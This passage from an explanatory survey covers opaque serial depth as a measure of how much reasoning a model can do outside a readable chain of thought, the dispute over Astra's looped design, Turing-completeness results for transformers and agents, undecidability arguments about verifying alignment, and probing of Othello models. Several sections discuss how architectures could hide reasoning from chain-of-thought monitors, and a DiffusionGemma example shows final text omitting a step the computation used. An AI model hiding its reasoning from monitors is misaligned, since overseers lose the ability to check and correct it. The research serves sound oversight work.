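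Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when each action can lead by chance to several different situations. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem in general. Brown-Cohen et al. expect a network of limited depth to struggle to plan much in one forward pass.

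### Opaque serial depth

Ten layers and ten thousand both count as constant depth in TC0, so the class can't be used to compare real models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a number for each model that would show how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. A model with a chain of thought can compute for a long time, but its results regularly pass through text that a person can read. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation between such readable points.

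They first define the depth of a function f as

$$\text{depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\in C}\ \text{length}(P)$$

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f, and P over the routes through C from input to output. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The number of gates may not exceed a fixed power of the number of weights. To get the opaque serial depth of a whole system, one marks which of its intermediate results are readable and measures the depth of each marked result, starting from the marked results that feed into it. The largest of these depths is the answer. For an ordinary language model, every token is readable, so the figure is the depth of one forward pass.

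Nobody can search through all possible circuits for the shallowest one. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own design already provides one. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has vectors of 1,152 numbers. Multiplying such a vector by one row of weights takes 1,152 multiplications, all at once, and then 11 rounds of adding in pairs, for 12 steps in total. A layer strings together several operations like this. It comes to 169 steps when attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and 181 when it covers the longest input the model accepts. The model has 22 layers of the first kind and four of the second, and needs 48 more steps to turn tokens into vectors and the last vector into scores for the next token:

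$$22\times 169+4\times 181+48=4{,}490$$

The same calculation gives these bounds for the whole family.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The bound rises almost in proportion to the number of layers. Input length has little effect, since doubling it adds 8 steps to the bound for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.

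Changes to the architecture can matter far more. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth grows with the number of tokens. A model can also reason by feeding its last hidden state back into its first layer instead of writing a token. If nobody can read those states, a thousand such steps multiply the depth by a thousand. If a model keeps unreadable memories between conversations and continues to build on them, the architecture sets no bound on the depth.

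### One model with two depths

The measure depends on what someone counts as readable, and this choice can change the result enormously. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, writes text by a process similar to image diffusion. It starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that mixes the candidate tokens.

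*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates two bounds on the model's depth, depending on whether the material between revisions is readable. If it is unreadable, all 48 revisions form one opaque computation with a bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If it is readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

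To see which figure is fairer, they limited each vector to tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3%. The model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so it doesn't seem to need whatever else the vectors contain. Most of the tokens they kept were guesses at the final text, for the same position or a nearby one, or had a similar meaning to it. These categories covered more than 85% of the tokens even in the first revisions.

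This is decent evidence that someone could read the intermediate states, but reading them does not always explain how the model reached its answer. In one example, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers, each calculated from earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text left out a digit that the calculation needed. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on details of this model's design and training, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make a future model's states much harder to read.

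### A definition that ignores legibility

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training a model. An intermediate result counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The model must not use new tokens that had no meaning in that material, and developers must not retrain it to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Training also must not send gradients back through the tokens, although it does so through hidden states.

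DiffusionGemma has a high depth under this rule because the vectors it passes between revisions count as unreadable, even if researchers can interpret them. A chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues defined the rule this way because nobody can measure before training how legible a model's text will be. They recommend using the measure to supplement direct tests of what a monitor can learn from a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers paraphrase the chain of thought and check whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, the model may have been using information beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

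The two definitions also count steps differently. For Sheffield and colleagues, a gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and an input of S tokens, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The approximation assumes slightly different proportions from this model's, but it still shows that the choice of gates can cut the depth of an unchanged network by more than half. A depth figure is therefore useful only next to another one calculated in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly suggest that developers with secret architectures report their depth as a multiple of a public model's. They also admit a flaw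 in the measure. It assigns DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of long chains of operations that do very little computing.

### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes the input through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future agents harder to monitor* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions to the report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the design and take it further.

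Looping a network's layers does not hide more reasoning than the same number of ordinary layers would. A 60-layer network that runs twice has about the same depth as a 120-layer network that runs once. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model.

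A developer has to train a new and more expensive model to add layers to an ordinary network, but may be able to make a looped network deeper after training by increasing the number of loops. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* mentions a small research model that its makers ran with up to 64 loops.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to the essay, which quotes his post. He also said that monitoring chains of thought was becoming less reliable for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, welcomed the information but pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model whose depth is adjustable and currently set low.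 He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth and whether that would improve its performance.

Pachocki's statement rules out the most alarming reading of the report, in which Astra does most of its reasoning in hidden loops. It is still hard to use as a measurement, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth and Pachocki doesn't explain in the quoted statement how the company counts it. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's most capable models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They add that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth is one possible cause, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

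A factor of two might also matter more than it sounds. The essay's author worked on a study of the longest tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning, with length measured by the time a person would need. Models with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long. If this held generally, twice the layers would mean tasks about six times as long. The author has little confidence in the exact figure because deeper models also differ in other ways. The author also expects loops to help less than new layers.

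### How much a depth limit rules out

Published depths are upper bounds on how much a model could compute in sequence. They may be far too high, and they can rank models wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates these bounds automatically, and its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than their manual ones. The program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all of them. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but their example had 28 layers and an input of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and an input of 128,000 tokens. When Engels and colleagues ran the program on Gemma 4, it gave 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version and 13,750 for a larger version without experts.

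A correct bound can also be too high to be useful. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once suggested that a model relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 steps in sequence without passing through words. By his count, a forward pass of GPT-3 has about 400 steps. Geoffrey Irving objects that such limits are far too loose. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his comment that experts on circuits, when he asked them, said a depth bound is informative only if it is very low. For example, each additional round in the five cups problem doubles the number of swaps that a network can handle, so a limit of a few hundred rounds would allow any list that anyone could write down.

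Networks can also replace steps with stored answers. A circuit can compute any function at low depth if it contains a table of every possible input and its output, which is why both definitions limit the number of gates. Real networks have room for smaller tables. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries is enough to combine any two rearrangements in one look-up. Ten swaps are possible, which makes 1,000 sequences of three, and a network that stored all their results could process three swaps at a time.

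The stored answer can also come from a long calculation that someone else did before training. In 2020, researchers used thousands of processor-years to factor RSA-250, a 250-digit product of two primes, and published the result. A model that has memorised the two factors can write them out without doing any arithmetic.

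## Repeated passes, memory and tools, and whether they make behaviour undecidable

A forward pass has a fixed depth, but the autoregressive loop can spread a long calculation over many passes. With unlimited memory, the loop can carry out any computation that a computer can. It doesn't follow that nobody can verify what these systems will do, though some researchers draw that conclusion.

### A Turing machine written out as text

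A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state (one of a finite list) determine which rule applies. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can calculate anything a modern computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can calculate anything a Turing machine can, given enough memory and time.

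A machine can add one to a binary number as follows. The head starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. On 1011, which is eleven, it takes three steps.

| Step | Reads | Writes | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | moves left |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | moves left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | stops |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

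A language model can't overwrite its earlier text, but it can write a log like this table, with one token per row. To produce the next row, it needs the machine's state, which the last token can record, and the symbol under the head. Adding up the moves so far gives the head's position. The symbol there is whatever the machine wrote on its last visit to that cell, or the original digit if it has never been there. Attention can do both look-ups, so a fixed number of layers is enough for each step.

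Pérez and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine without external memory. Brosamle and Eckstein (2026) explain in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the construction uses one output step for each step of the Turing machine, and that each output encodes the state, the written symbol and the head's movement. The proof assumed exact arithmetic and an older design, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output.

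In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the idea to the design that today's language models use and worked out how the number of intermediate tokens affects what a transformer can solve. The results below are for an input of n tokens and assume standard conjectures.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
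| About log n | Slightly more at most, and only problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Any task of tracking a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems with a polynomial-time algorithm |

With one token per swap to record where the ball is, the network can follow the ball through a list of any length. The last row comes from a pair of bounds:

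$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2+n^2\big)$$

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer solves with t(n) intermediate tokens, TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine solves in about t(n) steps, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A transformer can simulate t machine steps with t tokens, and a Turing machine can simulate t tokens in roughly t² steps. If t is polynomial, so is t², so transformers with polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in polynomial time.

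A chain of thought therefore removes the depth limit but does not reduce the number of steps the calculation takes. For instance, factoring a very long number by trying one prime after another would still take far too many tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal again assume log precision, and that attention gives equal weight to its top-scoring tokens and none to the rest. They also bar a position from attending to itself and slightly generalise how the network rescales its vectors. These are modest departures from real models. But they construct the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show whether training would find them.

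### Prompting an existing model to act as a computer

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's already trained model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, and designed prompts with which the system simulated a universal Turing machine. A universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description given as input, so one fixed set of rules can run every program. The model's weights stayed the same, but ordinary software parsed its outputs and did some of the computing.

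Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed that help. They used a Lag system, a model of computation from the 1960s that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Each symbol in the string therefore reaches the front in turn.

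"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" translates a universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols. With a single system prompt, gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all 2,027 rules correctly. The model always chose its most probable token, so the same two symbols should always produce the same output. Checking each rule once therefore covers computations of any length.

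This shows that a developer's training had already produced weights that could serve as the core of a universal computer. Gemini had further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the next-token objective. But the software stores a string that can grow without limit and adds each output to the far end of it, whereas normal text generation would put the output directly after the symbols the model had just read. A table with 2,027 entries could replace Gemini without changing the system's behaviour.

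The network in a universal system can thus be very simple. Cui, Wei and He (2026) go further in *Position* and point out that if the harness can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing complete regardless of which network is inside it.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) prove that no single transformer with fixed precision is Turing complete. Both theorems can be true because they hold different things fixed.

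Li and Wang's transformer has one layer and one attention head. It uses its context window, the recent text it can attend to, as a queue. Each new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. At every step, attention retrieves the oldest token, which holds a tape symbol, while the newest token holds the machine's state. The small neural network after the attention step then applies the rule for that symbol and state. The whole tape passes through the window repeatedly, much like the string in a Lag system.

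The window only has to be as long as the tape, however many steps the computation takes. In Li and Wang's notation,

$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)]=\mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

where the left side is the set of problems that such a transformer solves with a window of about s(n) tokens, and the right side is the set that a Turing machine solves with about s(n) cells of tape. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, shows why this matters. Solving it takes only enough memory to keep track of the current position, although the search may take an enormous number of steps. The simulation is slow, since t steps on a tape of s cells can take on the order of t × s tokens.

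Qiao and colleagues' proof is easiest to follow with sums of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1. Each length has a different answer, so a correct system must distinguish every length. A transformer with fixed precision can't do this once the sums are long enough. It locates tokens using signals built from sines and cosines, and rounding makes these signals repeat after some number of positions, C. A long run of identical text also saturates attention. Either each extra copy gets a weight that rounds to zero, or the total becomes too large to represent and that attention head outputs nothing.

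Qiao and colleagues show, layer by layer, that beyond some length, an input with k copies and one with k − C copies leave the network in the same final state. The network therefore writes the same next token for both, and the same argument applies to every later token. Since the two sums have different correct answers but the network gives the same answer to both, at least one must be wrong. Their definition of finite precision specifies how to handle totals that are too large, so the proof does not automatically cover every number format.

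| | Li and Wang | Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Fixed | Fixed |
| Attention | Only the highest-scoring token counts | Ordinary softmax attention |
| Window | Grows with the memory the task needs | All the text so far |
| Position signal | Reset for each window length | The same for every length |
| Result | Simulates any Turing machine | Fails on long enough sums |

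The crucial difference is the position signal. Li and Wang's signal marks the token at the far end of the window, so someone has to change it whenever a longer input needs a longer window. They count the result as the same transformer because its other parameters stay the same. Qiao and colleagues would count it as a different transformer for each length.

Cui and colleagues make the same distinction between a fixed system and a family of systems that grows with its input. They say most completeness proofs, including those of Pérez, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Li and Wang, are about families. They compare such a family to circuits, where each input length needs a new circuit and nobody calls any one circuit universal. That seems right about what "Turing complete" means. The limit applies only when inputs have no maximum length. Qiao and colleagues accept that for any maximum length, some transformer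 can give the same answers as a given Turing machine.

They also consider transformers with unlimited precision. Attention averages over the input, so the influence of any one earlier token fades as the input gets longer. In a network with L layers and n input tokens, changing one token before the last changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. With two layers, this bound shrinks by a factor of 500 as the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million. If a single earlier digit decides the answer, the right token's lead over the others must eventually fall below any fixed margin. It is still unknown whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing complete without such a margin.

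### What external memory adds

Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop that can call a transformer repeatedly and store text in an external memory. In their construction, one call decides whether to stop and another applies a single rule of the Turing machine being simulated. Simple tools, the same for every Turing machine, copy text out of the memory and write the result back. Such an agent is Turing complete even with fixed precision, because the memory holds the record of the computation and the transformer only has to compute one step at a time correctly.

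What a fixed transformer can do depends heavily on the kind of memory it is given. Cui and colleagues compared different ways for the harness to handle long text.

| What the harness does with text that exceeds the window | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | At most that of a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| Slides the window along the text and adds each new token at the very end | That of a machine with memory proportional to the input |
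| Does the same, but can add two tokens per step | Turing complete |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | Turing complete |

Adding one token and dropping one keeps the text the same length, so the second system never gets more memory than its input provided. The text can grow if the system adds two tokens for each one it drops.

There are far more million-token texts than thousand-token summaries, so some different texts must have the same summary, and a system that keeps only the summary can't tell them apart. No fixed system that keeps only such summaries can check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical, or add arbitrarily long numbers. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use summaries when their context fills up, but they can also save files, which gives them an external memory.

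### Possible, learned and reliable

Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They add that its existence does not mean a transformer would learn to work this way. Gemini's 2,027 rules are evidence about what training produced in one model, but they do not show how often a system gets long calculations right under ordinary conditions.

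Qiao and colleagues tested this with 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, a model received the whole expression and could reason in text before answering. In the other, an agent repeatedly prompted the model to choose the next operator, then to calculate that one operation, and wrote the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave the model no feedback on whether its outputs were correct.

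On expressions with 30 operators, the agent beat the single model by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because it made more calls and an error in any of them could make the answer wrong. Over the whole test, GLM-4.5-Air scored 73% alone and 83% as an agent, even though the agent design is Turing complete in theory. Using the agent cut mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126 but raised failures of format or length from 11 to 90. These models are fairly weak by the standards of 2026, so we can infer little about current systems from their error rates.

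### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has argued that writing an answer token by token is bound to fail on long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, then the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of error, the probability of making no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 after 100 tokens and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises the probability at 1,000 tokens to only about 0.37.

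The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every error is permanent. In practice, a model can detect that a result looks wrong, or run a program's tests and fix what fails. Suppose that at each step a correct calculation goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one gets fixed with probability r. After many steps, the probability that the calculation is correct approaches r/(e + r). If e is 0.01 and r is 0.2, that probability is about 95% after either 100 or 10,000 steps.

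How well this reply works depends on r. An agent can easily fix a wrong digit in a draft, but it cannot recover a file after deleting the only copy. Models can also fail to detect their own mistakes, and if r is close to zero, LeCun's formula applies again. The agent in Qiao and colleagues' experiment is near that case because nothing checked its work. With 30 operators and two calls for each, it needed about 60 correct calls in a row. To succeed half the time, it would need 98.9% accuracy on each call.

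The formula also doesn't include the training objective. It applies to any process that runs in unchecked steps, such as long division by hand or computation with faulty memory. Memory chips occasionally flip a bit, so engineers added codes that detect and repair these errors. Next-token training may affect how often a model errs and how well it recovers, but the exponential decline comes from running many steps without correction.

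### Rule 110

People who think a simple local objective can produce general computation sometimes point to Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
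| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the cellular automaton Rule 110 produces 11, then 111, then 1101, growing to the left. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing complete, given an endless row with a suitable starting pattern. A rule in which each update depends on only three cells can therefore carry out any computation, so a local rule does not imply limited behaviour.

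But the automaton computes by applying the rule in the table again and again, whereas the next-token loss is a score that developers use during training, and a deployed model never executes it. If anything in a language model corresponds to Rule 110, it is the forward pass, which is neither simple nor local in this sense, since attention can draw on the whole text. Schuurmans and colleagues' Lag system is a much closer match because it also applies a small fixed rule repeatedly.

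Rule 110 therefore can't show that training on a local score will produce a universal system, or even that local rules are usually universal. Rule 0, for example, turns every cell to 0 whatever its neighbours hold, so the row goes blank after one step.

### Rice's theorem

If a language model with memory can run any program, the limits on what anyone can know about programs seem to apply to it. The most general of these limits is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never outputting the word *attack*. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

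The proof uses Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will print the word "attack". To find out whether a program M stops on input i, somebody could write a wrapper that ignores its own input, runs M on i, discards the result, and then prints "attack". The wrapper prints the word exactly when M stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can always do. A similar wrapper works for any other property of behaviour.

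The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. An algorithm can easily count a program's lines or a network's layers.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume that a program can check whether any given output is acceptable. Even so, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary AI system whether all its outputs would be acceptable. They illustrate this with a model that runs a copy of the alignment verifier on itself and, if the verdict is "aligned", produces an unacceptable output.

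Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the expressive power a system needs to be generally intelligent also prevents any algorithm from certifying its safety. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses such results in a broader case against treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once. He cites Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who showed that for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

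### Why the theorem rules out less than it seems to

Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program, while an evaluator usually has one system to check. Engineers have proved important properties of particular compilers and operating-system kernels, even though every general-purpose programming language is Turing complete. The theorem also rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. A checker that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be useful. A developer could deploy only systems that have been proved safe, although this would mean rejecting some safe systems that lack a proof.

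Some questions remain undecidable even when the system is fixed, though. No algorithm can predict, for every starting string, whether the prompted Gemini model with an unlimited string will eventually stop. But an evaluator already knows that some input could make it produce a forbidden result, because a universal system can run every program, including one that produces that result. The useful question is what the system does with the inputs it is likely to receive, and undecidability theorems don't address that.

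Deployed systems are also finite. Schuurmans notes that a deterministic language model that reads strings of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat the same steps forever. Running it long enough would therefore settle any question about its behaviour on a given input, but this can be impractical, since a window of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts. Melo and colleagues add that exhaustively checking one computer requires a much larger one, which would then need checking too.

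Gumbau Mezquita replies to the point about finiteness with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. But this theorem, too, only rules out one method that works for all cases. He accepts that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation.

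Gumbau Mezquita's objection has more force for a system that rewrites itself, since a proof about the current version may not cover later ones. He shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. A developer could still reject any change that lacks a new proof that the property will hold. He counts such measures as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but a somewhat less general system may be worth accepting.

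Melo and colleagues prefer to design systems so that people can check them. A developer can build an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. A simpler method is to filter the network's output, replacing anything the judge rejects with a default answer that the judge is known to accept. For a network that should output a probability, the filter could force every number into the range from 0 to 1.

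This guarantee holds only if the network always stops. A single forward pass does, but a loop might not. A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. If someone then puts the model inside an agent whose own outputs determine when it stops, the system may again run forever. The judge also checks only single outputs, and a series of acceptable outputs could still have an unacceptable result. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty, and nobody knows how to write one for a property such as "does not harm the user".

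### The cost of checking a network

Even for a single forward pass, where every question is decidable, a proof can take a huge amount of computation. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once we know which units are passing their input through, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly check whether its output can exceed some limit. But each unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some combinations can't occur, and a good solver will rule out many others without examining them individually.

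No known method avoids this explosion in every case. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that all known algorithms for it can take exponential time. For transformers in which attention selects a single token, he cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that verifying simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

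These results describe the worst case, and Großmann notes that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A developer might train a network to be easy to check, or instead prove a property of the harness, such as that no output can reach the internet without a person's approval. Such a proof can hold whatever the network computes, because it relies on software that people wrote and can read. It would cover only the routes in its model of the system, so a flaw in the hardware or a careless reviewer could still let something through.

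## What has been found inside trained networks

To learn what a particular network computes, researchers usually run it, measure its hidden states and sometimes change them, rather than try to prove anything about it. They have found that some networks trained on next-token prediction use a mechanism that works the same way across a whole domain, while others use a collection of shortcuts, each of which handles only some inputs.

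### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from a network's hidden states. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the hidden states at one layer, fit the probe to them, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, as did the maps that recovered belief states from Shai and colleagues' transformers. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

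A probe can predict a variable accurately even when the network does not compute or use it. A nonlinear probe may compute the variable itself from other information in the hidden states. The variable may also be so easy to guess from the input that a probe could predict it from almost any encoding of that input. Or the network may carry the information without ever using it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information in a network.

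Intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the hidden states partway through a forward pass to encode a different value of the variable, then let the rest of the pass run. If the network uses the variable, its output should change to fit the new value. A random change of the same size is a useful control, since almost any large disturbance alters the output somehow.

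### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show whose disc is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, with no board and no rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another copy on the rest. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

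A nonlinear probe read the contents of the board's squares from the trained network with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the hidden states until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was not just reproducing memorised positions from its training.

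Linear probes failed in this study, with error rates above 20%, so the nonlinear probe may have been computing the board itself, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt by showing that linear probes work well when they classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which is the information required to find a legal move. The same pattern in the hidden states therefore means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black and white fails. Simple vector arithmetic on the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions also changes the predicted moves.

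### Later tests of the Othello result

A probe's score needs to be compared with what one could guess without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated such a baseline for the Othello probes from the moves alone, using who placed each disc but ignoring every change of colour. This baseline got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got 74%, so its score was no evidence that the network tracks the board. The linear probe for mine and yours got 99%, which is more than 90% of the way from its own baseline to a perfect score, so the network computes how discs change colour.

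The board is a general representation, but the network may not compute it in a general way. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a finding from "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues. One neuron, a unit in the small neural network that follows the attention step, fires after a particular kind of trapping move and updates the record of the trapped discs. The network seems to have many separate detectors for particular patterns, whereas a program would follow each line of discs with a single loop. The resulting board is still accurate if the detectors cover nearly every case.

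Besides the network's top prediction, Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gave to illegal moves, which grew during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished the kinds of violation, but the researchers did not test whether the network uses this information.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for move sequences that make game-playing models err. When a model predicted an illegal move, the board that a probe read from its hidden states tended to be more accurate than the prediction. Training the network and a board probe together hardly reduced the errors. The study concludes that the probed board has only a weak causal link to the predictions. That conclusion is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues' interventions if the network uses the board in most positions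 but something else overrides it in unusual ones. *Emergent Linear Representations* reported hints that several circuits predict legal moves near the end of a game.

Small networks performed well in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and one with four layers and one head gave intervention results similar to those of the full-sized network.

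The training data matter much more. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared the network trained on random games with one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games. When they replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games. The championship network failed immediately, and it also usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. The networks had the same design and objective, but the championship collection held only about 140,000 games, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

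### Planning a rhyme

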